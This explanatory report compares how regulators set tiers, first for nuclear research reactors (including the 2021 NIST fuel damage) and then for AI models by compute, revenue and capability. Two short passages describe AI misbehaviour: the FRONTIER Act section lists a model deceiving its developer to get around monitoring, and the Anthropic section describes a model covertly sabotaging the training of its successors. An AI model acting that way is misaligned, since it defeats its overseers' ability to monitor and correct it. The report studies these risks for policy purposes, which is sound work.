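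The missing quantity is the source term, which the NRC's current rules (eCFR, *§ 50.2 Definitions*) define as the amount and mix of radioactive material released from the fuel, together with its form and the timing of the release. Power indicates how much material is in the core, but not what fraction would get out. Suppose a 20 MW reactor would release 1 per cent of its iodine in its worst accident and a 5 MW reactor would release 10 per cent. The smaller reactor would release two and a half times as much iodine, even though the old rule could have put it in the lighter class.

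The NRC now classifies a reactor as a testing facility, the stricter class, if the calculated dose to anyone outside the controlled area during a postulated accident exceeds 1 rem. A rem is a unit of radiation dose weighted for biological harm, and 1 rem is about three years of natural background radiation in the United States. The Commission can also put a reactor in the stricter class because of its design or use, which lets it cover cases that the calculation might miss.

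The figure comes from the Environmental Protection Agency, which recommends that people shelter or evacuate if they could receive 1 to 5 rem in the early phase of an accident, but not if they would receive less. The NRC had previously compared research-reactor accidents with its annual exposure limit for a member of the public during normal operation, which fell from 0.5 to 0.1 rem in 1994. An NRC appeal board had already decided in 1972, in a case about Columbia University's reactor, that 0.5 rem was too restrictive for accidents. The new threshold is therefore ten times looser than the one it replaced for research reactors, but there is a documented reason for it.

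### The duties in each class

The table compares the main duties. The research column describes reactors licensed under section 104.

| Duty | Research reactor | Testing facility | Power reactor under the traditional rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident dose used to judge the design | 1 rem | 25 rem to the whole body, 300 rem to the thyroid | 25 rem |
| Emergency planning zone | Set by power, often just the building or its immediate surroundings | Set by power, 400 metres at NIST | About 10 miles for airborne exposure, 50 miles for food and water |
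| Operators during normal running | One at the controls, with a senior operator on call | The same | At least two senior operators and two operators for a single unit |
| Routine inspection | Yearly at 2 MW or more, every two years below that | Yearly at NIST | Inspectors based at the plant |
| Licence term | No expiry after a review under modern guidance | Up to 40 years, renewable | Up to 40 years, renewable |

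The smallest reactors must meet the strictest dose limit because staying within 1 rem qualifies them for the lighter class of regulation. If a reactor's worst accident would not justify an evacuation, the NRC can safely require much less planning, staffing and inspection. The NRC allows a higher calculated accident dose for a power station because the station has evacuation plans, more operators and several layers of safety equipment.

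These doses are yardsticks for the safety analysis, and the NRC stresses that it does not permit people to receive them. The safety analysis is the document in which an applicant describes the reactor and works out what could go wrong. For research reactors, the agency's main guidance on what it should contain is NUREG-1537, published in 1996. The applicant postulates a "maximum hypothetical accident", more severe than anything likely to happen, and calculates the dose, but does not need to show how rare the accident is. A university has to show that even a very bad accident would do little harm outside the building, whereas an aircraft maker usually has to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable.

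Power reactor applicants have to analyse many sequences of equipment failure, show that the safety systems would handle them, and estimate the probability of damage to the core.

NRC guidance sets emergency zones for research and test reactors according to their power. Up to 2 MW, the zone ends at the boundary of the area under the operator's control. It extends to 100 metres for reactors up to 10 MW, 400 metres up to 20 MW and 800 metres up to 50 MW, and the NRC decides case by case above that. The 10-mile zone around a large power station covers about 1,600 times the area of the zone around NIST's reactor, although the station's reactor is only about 170 times as powerful. So the zones don't simply scale with the hazard. The smaller ones reflect low pressures and temperatures as well as low power, and an administrative preference for round numbers.

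Research and power reactors differ just as much in the staff available to meet these duties. According to the NRC, staffing at non-power facilities ranges from one part-time employee at some low-power reactors to four or five full-time employees at larger ones, and the people who handle licensing usually have other jobs too.

Although research reactors are generally regulated more lightly than power reactors, they have faced a broader review at licence renewal. When a power reactor's licence comes up for renewal, the NRC looks mainly at how the plant is ageing. It had never defined the scope of renewal for research reactors, so from 1976 it reviewed them almost as if they were new. The agency postponed this work after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and again after the attacks of September 2001, and a backlog grew. In 2009 it began limiting the review for reactors below 2 MW to the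 most safety-significant matters, chiefly the design and operation of the reactor, the accident analysis and the operating limits. Larger reactors still got the full review.

The 2024 rule removed the expiry date from most research reactor licences. The NRC reasoned that the radiological risk is low, the few parts that age are easy to monitor, and the designs change slowly. Operators must instead update their safety analysis at least every five years, and Justia's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission February 12, 2025* (2025) records the order that set the first due dates. The NRC expects the whole rule to save operators $5.5 million and itself $12 million over 20 years. Renewal used to force a review of the whole facility, so without it more depends on routine inspection.

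### Grading without exemptions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that publishes nuclear safety standards, has a more systematic method. Under the IAEA's *Use of a graded approach in the application of the safety requirements* (2023), the current edition of its Safety Guide SSG-22, all the agency's safety requirements apply to every research reactor and "cannot be waived", but the effort an operator must make to meet each one varies.

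The operator or regulator first places the whole facility in one of three hazard categories. A high-hazard reactor could cause significant radiation exposure beyond its site, a medium-hazard reactor only within the site, and a low-hazard reactor only within the reactor hall and connected experimental areas. The guide lists eleven factors for choosing the category, starting with power. Others include the potential source term, fuel type, containment quality, the experiments and the distance to the nearest population.

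The next step is to judge, for each requirement, how much the equipment or activity it covers matters to safety. That judgment determines, among other things, how deep the analysis must go, how often tests are done and what level of approval a change needs. Every reactor must have a safety analysis report, but a high-power reactor's report will usually need to discuss accidents in more detail. Two pieces of equipment in the same building can also receive very different treatment.

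This second step guards against treating everything in a low-hazard facility as unimportant. Because the IAEA allows expert judgement, two experts might reasonably grade the same pump differently, which makes the method less predictable than a fixed 10 MW threshold. To limit this variation, the IAEA asks for a written justification and a review of each judgement. The fuel damage at NIST in 2021 shows why grading should account for the importance of individual tasks.

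### The fuel damage at NIST

NIST's reactor is in Gaithersburg, Maryland, a suburb of Washington. It produces 20 MW, and about 3,000 researchers a year use its neutrons. The core contains 30 fuel elements, which operators replace or rearrange roughly every six weeks. Each element must latch into a metal grid so that the cooling water flowing up through the core cannot push it out of place. At the time, operators worked from above with long tools and could not see the latches, so they relied on written procedures to tell whether an element had latched.

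On 4 January 2021, operators at the NIST reactor rearranged the fuel. The NRC concluded from video that one fuel element latched at first and that a later height check probably knocked it loose (special inspection report, 2022). Operators then did the final rotation check incorrectly. The dimensions of NIST's new refuelling tools also made that check unreliable. Over the following month, staff repeatedly started and stopped the main pumps to keep an outdoor cooling tower from freezing, which moved the loose element further out of position.

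Operators began starting the reactor at 8.16 on the morning of 3 February. Shortly after 9.10, the power suddenly fell from about 17 MW to around half its full level, although nobody had touched the controls and no automatic system had acted. Within thirty seconds, a monitor above the coolant detected fission products. A minute later, radiation in the exhaust stack triggered an automatic shutdown. The ventilation system switched to its emergency mode, the doors closed, and the staff left the building after checking that the pumps were still cooling the core.

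The loose element had come to rest at an angle, three to four inches too high, and too little water was flowing through it. Its metal casing passed the 450°C safety limit and partly melted. The alloy melts between about 580 and 650°C. Inspectors later found once-molten metal on the grid and in the element's nozzle, which it almost completely blocked.

Six workers had radioactive contamination on their skin or clothes, but their doses were a small fraction of the legal limits. Some krypton, xenon and caesium escaped through the stack. Government modellers estimated that the highest possible dose at the 400-metre boundary was 0.008 millirem, about as much as a person receives from natural background radiation in 15 minutes. The annual limit for the public is 100 millirem.

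The NRC sent a special inspection team and identified seven apparent violations, including inadequate procedures for fuel handling, start-up and emergencies. It also judged that NIST's account of the causes was incomplete and left out weaknesses in NIST's safety culture. In August 2022 the agency and NIST settled the matter with a legally binding order, whose requirements included an outside review of that culture. The NRC imposed no fine. It authorised a restart in March 2023, more than two years after the shutdown. Operators must now check the latches with a camera.

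### What the light tier missed

There were many warning signs before the accident. The Inspector General found that NIST's records showed nine unlatched elements between 1981 and 2009 and at least four partly latched ones between 2016 and 2020. NRC inspectors had reviewed the later logs and reported no problem. NIST's own audit committee had warned of complacency in 2019. In the five years before the accident, no inspector had watched operators check the latches.

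The NRC's procedures for research reactors of 2 MW or more list at least 82 things to verify each year and allow about 80 hours for them, including four for fuel movement. One NRC official called this "totally inadequate for a facility like NIST". The guidance suggested about 37 direct observations a year, but inspectors at NIST averaged 14. Most of the procedures dated from 2004.

Other reactors had similar problems. Across four other sites in the same inspection class, inspectors watched fuel being moved at only one site, in one year, from 2018 to 2022. The University of Texas ran its reactor for nine months with two fuel elements of a type its licence did not allow, though this caused no fuel damage. It had asked the NRC to permit them in 2008 and again in 2010, and withdrew each request after the agency failed to act on it.

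The NRC's staff accepted that inspectors should see more of the important work in person, and promised to schedule visits to coincide with it. But they found no gap in the inspection programme, and pointed out that the accident was far milder than the one NIST had analysed for its licence. After the accident, NIST also said that it and the NRC had already concluded that the public would stay safe if fuel failed in this way.

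The staff are right about the consequences. Operators, procedures and inspectors all failed to catch the error, yet people nearby received almost no dose because the reactor was small, its coolant was at low pressure and its building filtered the air. The minimum-regulation tier is based on the assumption that accidents will turn out this way. But this was a single accident involving one of 30 fuel elements, so it is weaker evidence about what would happen in a worse one.

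The Inspector General has the better case on prevention. Every reactor in the inspection class, which ran from 2 MW to 20 MW, had the same estimated inspection hours, even though NIST refuelled about eight times a year by a method that one inspector described as very complicated. Power was a poor guide to how often someone could make a serious mistake. The IAEA's second step would have singled out the latch check, whatever the facility's overall category, because getting it wrong could melt fuel. A few more hours of inspection would also have been a small burden compared with two years without the reactor.

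### From reactor size to calculated dose

Since 2023 the NRC has also begun to base emergency planning for new power reactors on potential radiation dose instead of reactor size. The traditional 10-mile emergency planning zone suits large reactors cooled by ordinary water. The same zone around a reactor a tenth of the size could force a county to plan for an evacuation that no credible accident would require.

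The NRC issued an alternative emergency-planning rule, 10 CFR 50.160, in November 2023. Applicants who use it calculate where a person could receive more than 1 rem in the 96 hours after a release. The calculation must consider the likelihood of accidents, their source terms and how quickly they would develop, as well as the weather. The planning zone covers the area where people could exceed that dose and would need prompt protective measures arranged in advance. If the zone lies entirely within the site, the NRC does not require a dedicated offsite radiological plan. The operator must still show through exercises and other measures that its staff can respond.

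As a rough calculation, suppose the dose from a release at a 3,400 MW reactor drops to 1 rem at 10 miles (16 kilometres), and that dose falls with distance raised to the power of 1.5. For a 300 MW reactor that released the same fraction of its core, the dose would drop to 1 rem at about 3.2 kilometres. If better fuel cut the fraction released to a tenth of that, the distance would shrink to about 700 metres, which might be inside the plant's fence. A zone set by power alone would not shrink with the better fuel.

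Size still affects which facilities can use the dose-based rule. The rule is open to non-power facilities, reactors cooled by something other than ordinary water, and small modular reactors, which the eCFR defines as producing up to 1,000 MW of heat per module. A power reactor that is cooled by ordinary water and produces slightly more heat than that cannot use the rule, however good its containment.

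Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for commercial nuclear plants, applies the same thinking to the whole design. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains that the NRC wrote its existing rules, Parts 50 and 52, largely for big water-cooled reactors, and that many newer designs do not fit them. A reactor cooled by molten salt, for example, does not need some of the equipment that those rules assume. Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write rules that would work for any technology. Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that this happened during a wider rewrite of NRC rules prompted by a presidential order.

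The change resembles the FAA's rewrite of Part 23. Applicants have more freedom to choose design features but must show that the plant as a whole meets the required level of safety. The version of Part 53 that the NRC proposed in 2024 kept the 25 rem reference value for serious accidents and added an assessment of overall risk. The final rules, as published in the eCFR, also grade equipment within a plant. The top class is "safety-related". A middle class, "non-safety-related but safety-significant", may need special treatment but doesn't have to meet every requirement of the top class. This grading is similar to the second step of the IAEA's method.

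Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) emphasises that Part 53 is optional and leaves the older routes open. Part 53 also does not change the division by purpose. A university reactor stays under Part 50 and the minimum-regulation clause. A company may still be able to try out a new design as a testing facility first.

Calculated dose is a closer measure of actual harm than thermal power, but it is harder to establish. A reactor's power is stated in its licence, while a dose depends on assumptions about how the fuel fails, how much material sticks to the walls and the wind direction. For a new type of reactor, there may be no accident to check those assumptions against. Results can differ between models even for a release that has already happened. When government experts ran three models on the NIST release, the highest doses they produced ranged from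 0.00035 to 0.008 millirem, a more than twentyfold spread. The spread hardly matters in that case because every result was less than 1/12,000 of the annual limit, but for a proposed reactor with a calculated dose of half a rem, it would leave the reactor's class in doubt.

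## How do AI laws and bills set tiers by training compute and developer size?

AI laws mostly sort models by training compute, a single number like a reactor's thermal power. US laws also use the developer's revenue, which is not a factor in the FAA's design rules. In the US laws, compute usually determines whether a developer has any duties, and revenue determines how heavy those duties are.

Most of the thresholds in force are 10^25 or 10^26 operations. GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's main threshold of 10^25 and below the American threshold of 10^26.

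### The European Union: 10^23 and 10^25

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act sets no compute threshold for this category, so the European Commission added one in its July 2025 guidelines. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video. A model that can only play chess is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 operations.

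Developers in this tier must keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts developers of most open-source models from the first two duties.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", which gives its developer heavier duties for testing, incident reporting and security. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of it becoming clear that the model will meet it, so notice can be due before training ends.

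The developer can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that the model's characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk. The Commission can also move a model that falls below 10^25 into the stricter tier, based on factors such as its size, its benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it. The NRC has a similar power over research reactors with an unusual design or use. In both systems, officials can change the tier when the measured quantity gives the wrong one, but this makes it harder for developers to predict their tier. Critics dispute whether 10^25 is still the right default.

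The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. Since August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of their safety tests. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, presumably because a fairly small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen.

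The order also required companies to report any cluster of networked computers in a single data centre that could theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take just under twelve days. The government would therefore know which companies had the hardware to cross the model threshold, even if they had not declared a training run.

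President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislatures and members of Congress have continued to use 10^26.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature first adopted the 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required safety plans and created a legal duty to take reasonable care against disasters. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), no research had found that models above 10^26 were especially likely to be catastrophic. Most supporters treated the threshold as a rough way to capture the generation after GPT-4. The NRC's old 10 MW line similarly lacked a documented technical basis. Legislators later added a requirement that the training compute cost at least $100 million, because critics expected cheaper chips to bring ordinary models over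 the threshold.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026, kept the compute threshold and dropped the cost condition. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

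Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, including its intended uses and restrictions, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

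California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. The law sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its report.

Amendments in 2026 brought New York's RAISE Act close to California's law, and it uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Its requirements take effect in January 2027. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

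The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies Illinois as the third state with a frontier law, also built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports signs of an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

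Under this approach, the developer writes its own standard and the state enforces it. An aircraft maker can often propose its own method of proof, but it can't choose how often a catastrophic failure may occur. A California developer has much more freedom to decide what level of risk is acceptable, provided it publishes its approach and follows it.

The revenue threshold reflects who can afford to comply, but it is a poor guide to danger. As with the NRC's commercial test for research reactors, two companies could release identical models and have different duties because one had $510 million in sales and the other $490 million. A well-funded laboratory that has not sold anything stays in California's lighter tier no matter how powerful its model is.

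### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began with a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft limited the term "frontier developer" to companies with more than $50 million in revenue, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify large frontier developers. A company with less revenue would therefore have been exempt from the frontier duties, whatever models it had trained. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers.

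The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, defines a frontier developer as any company that trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if revenue exceeded $5 billion and spending reached $10 billion. Companies would repeat this calculation every month. The Commerce Department could raise any of these figures by regulation but not lower them.

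Every frontier developer would publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

A large developer would also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department, pay a fee and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its framework. A very large developer would also have to hire a second organisation, licensed by the government, to judge whether the framework was good enough. This verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and its assessment would cover the developer's internal use of models as well as public releases.

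The bill's standard for "good enough" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The definition sets no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be, so a verifier could accept a riskier model because it was more useful. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree about this. The FAA also weighs costs against safety, but it does so when it sets a standard, and the maker then has to meet a stated failure rate.

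Very large developers would choose and hire their verifiers, which gives verifiers some reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules and licence revocation. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored.

Breaches of the reporting and framework duties could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. The US attorney general would enforce these duties, and state attorneys general could too if they opted in to receive incident reports.

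Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a Republican cosponsor, Scott Franklin, as saying the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". The bill does this by keeping companies in the lowest tier unless they have both high revenue and high spending. This leaves a gap, because a laboratory that had spent $15 billion and earned $40 million would have no federal duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor.

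The table compares the numerical thresholds in the EU law, the revoked order, two of the state laws and the July bill.

| Scheme | Training compute | Developer size | Main duties | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose | Over 10^23, as a guide | Any | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Over 10^25, rebuttable | Any | As above, plus notice, testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | European Commission |
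| US executive order, revoked 2025 | Over 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Any | Reports on training, security and test results | Department of Commerce |
| California SB 53, frontier | Over 10^26 | Any | Report with each release, incident reports within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services receives reports, no fine |
| California SB 53, large | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in a year | As above, plus a published framework and risk summaries | Attorney general |
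| New York RAISE Act, large | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million revenue in a year | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Department of Financial Services and attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act (July), frontier | Over 10^26 | Any | Report with each release, incident reports within 72 hours | Commerce Department and attorneys general |
| FRONTIER Act (July), large | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | As above, plus a framework, yearly audit and registration | Commerce Department and attorneys general |
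| FRONTIER Act (July), very large | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | As above, plus a licensed verifier | Commerce Department and attorneys general |

Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, called the July bill unusually promising. According to the newsletter, the bill would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally let states regulate how people deploy and use AI.

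Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that this would take effect immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines lend some support to the objection. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the department licensed the first available one. The group also complained that developers would still decide whether to release a seriously dangerous model. According to Policy Gradients, the bill would let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. But officials would have to find a reason to step in, whereas an aircraft maker has to get approval first.

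### Three proposals in December 2026

By early December Congress had three stronger proposals to consider. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Like the July version, it sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verifiers. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

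Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, goes further and would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. This is the closest of the three to a type certificate, though it also uses independent verifiers for testing. Hashim and colleagues say the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

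The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, even for internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced the outline in November, calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws.

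The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or the inputs used to develop them. Since compute is one of those inputs, the government could presumably cap it as well as use it to sort models. Hashim and colleagues say these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. They call the timetable the draft's biggest problem. Emergency orders to halt a model would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to begin.

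The MONITOR and SAFE proposals impose heavier duties than California does, so they need either a more accurate threshold or a quick way to exempt models that turn out to be safe and cover dangerous ones below the threshold.

### Treaties that ban training above a line

The FAA sets no maximum weight for certifying an airliner, so a maker can try to show that an aircraft of any size is safe. Some proposed AI treaties would instead ban anyone from training a model above a set level of compute.

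*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set compute thresholds. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training above 10^25 operations. Scher and colleagues would ban it above 10^24 and monitor it from 10^22. They would also ban using more than 10^23 operations to further train an existing model. Miotti and colleagues would ban training above 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25, as would Aguirre. The highest threshold for a training ban is a thousand times the lowest, and the first two proposals would have prohibited GPT-4.

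Three of the proposals also limit the speed of hardware, which restricts how fast anyone could break the ban. Miotti and colleagues would prohibit clusters faster than 10^19 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take more than three years to reach 10^27 operations. Aguirre's limit of 10^20 operations per second would allow it in under four months. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster of 16 or more Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 16 of them at full speed could reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24.

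A lower threshold covers more models but is harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more, because they draw around 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. A group of 1,000 chips can use the same sort of chiller as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. If someone is hiding the chips, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 might escape detection. Miotti and colleagues' limit of 10^19 operations per second corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100s, close to the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. Scher and colleagues' 16-chip threshold is far below that size, so inspectors would depend on sales records, informants and control of new chips from the factory onwards.

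Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of September 2026 is the domestic proposal closest to these treaties. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that it would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its ban applies to a level of ability, which is harder to measure in advance than a quantity of compute.

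### Spending in place of compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan want to regulate AI by company instead of by model. A developer would take on duties once its yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passed a set amount. They note that US regulators already take this approach in insurance and financial services, where risky products change quickly.

They argue in part that compute thresholds miss important models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A threshold based on OpenAI's spending would have brought o1-mini under regulation along with the company's larger models.

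Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that compute is becoming hard to count. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and lawmakers have to decide whether the repeated work counts. They also have to decide how to treat compute used to generate artificial training data, and models that keep learning after release. A harder question is whether a successor trained below the threshold should inherit the legal status of a regulated model that helped to invent its more efficient design. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers can answer such questions, but that states may answer them differently, so the same model could be regulated in New York and exempt in California. Companies would also have a reason to arrange their training to stay below the threshold.

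Their strongest argument is that some risks aren't tied to any one model. A developer may need to protect an unpublished algorithm from spies, or watch for an employee who could sabotage its safety systems. They also think that, for now, regulation should mainly help governments and the public understand the risks, which requires access to the leading companies before anyone has identified a dangerous model.

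Spending is also a proxy, and it is not always easy to measure. The July FRONTIER bill counts all spending on AI development, training, security and evaluation, not only spending on frontier models. On its own, this test would put a carmaker with a large self-driving programme in the same position as a chatbot developer. It would also count money spent on safety tests, so a cautious company would reach the heavier tier sooner. Accountants can audit these figures, but someone must still decide how to divide the salary of a researcher who works on both advertising and chatbots, or how to value computing time that a cloud company provides in return for shares.

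A spending threshold would also miss a small company that used distillation to copy a leading model's abilities cheaply, and a compute threshold could miss it too. Ball and Ramakrishnan are concerned with new risks at the frontier, where they say a system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and only five to ten US companies compete. This is a good answer to this objection if the aim is to learn about new dangers early, but it is less convincing if the aim is to prevent harm after the methods have spread.

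Compute has another advantage for a law such as the MONITOR Act, because a licensing authority must know which models need approval and a company's annual spending doesn't identify them. The authority can also apply a compute threshold before training begins.

The July bill covers only developers that have trained a model with high compute and, for the upper tiers, also spend heavily. The carmaker would have no duties because it has trained no 10^26 model, but neither would a company that spends $10 billion and keeps every model at 5 × 10^25. The bill also applies the safety framework only to frontier models, so a small model like o1-mini could fall outside it even at a very large developer. This is much of what Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid.

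Spending seems the better basis for duties that apply to the whole company, such as security, audits and whistleblower protection. Testing and approval apply to particular models, so they still need a threshold that identifies those models.

### One developer under each scheme

Suppose a company with $600 million in annual revenue has trained a general-purpose chatbot with 3 × 10^25 operations and wants to sell it in Europe and the United States.

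The model's training compute is three times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The company must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties unless it can rebut the presumption of systemic risk. If it breaks the rules, it could be fined up to 3 per cent of its turnover, or $18 million, which is close to the Act's alternative maximum of €15 million.

Under SB 53, the same company has no duties because it has not trained a model above 10^26, even though its revenue is above the $500 million threshold. New York's law and the July FRONTIER bill give the same result. The 2023 executive order would not have required the company to report the model either, but it would have had to report any computing cluster faster than 10^20 operations per second. The December proposals would also place no duties on the company if Congress kept the 10^26 threshold. If Congress chose 10^25, the company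 might need a licence under the MONITOR Act or have government evaluators in its offices under the SAFE AI Act.

The treaty proposals by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues would have prohibited the training run. The proposals by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre would have allowed it with a licence.

The company might or might not meet a spending trigger. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its full speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so the training run takes roughly 21 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that is about $42 million. The company also pays staff and runs experiments, so its total spending would be higher, but that total could still be well below a $1 billion threshold.

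Now suppose the company begins training a successor with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It immediately becomes a large frontier developer in California and must publish a safety framework. Under the July bill, it would pass the $50 million revenue test, but if it had spent only $900 million on AI over three years, it would remain in the lowest federal tier, and the bill would not require it to publish a framework or hire an auditor. If its annual revenue then fell to $450 million, it would move to California's lighter tier the following year, even if it still sold the same model.

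## How would tiers based on capability work?

Under capability tiers, testers find out what a model can do, and the developer's duties depend on the results. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would need strong safeguards even if its training took few operations, while a much larger model with no dangerous abilities would need few safeguards. A company's duties would no longer depend on whether training its next model took 9 × 10^25 or 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

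AI companies wrote the first such schemes for themselves. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework of this kind.

### The companies' own thresholds

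The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. It has four thresholds, and Anthropic thinks every leading developer should be able to make a strong argument for safety at each one.

| What the model can do | What the developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Neither its products nor stolen weights will make catastrophic attacks by individuals and small teams significantly more likely |
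| Stand in for the few world-class experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | The same, even for well-funded teams |
| Act alone and covertly, where people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets | The model will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers | All of this to a higher standard, including against hostile states and the company's own staff |

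The sabotage threshold depends on both what a model can do and how people use it. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors.

Anthropic defines the research threshold most precisely, and for now applies it only to AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times better, a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. The company would compare the new pace with the fastest it had seen over at least three generations of models without much help from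 AI. Someone would still have to judge how much of the change came from automation rather than extra staff or chips.

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed any of the other thresholds, or which safeguards will then be enough. It concedes that one company's idea of a good safety argument may be very different from another's.

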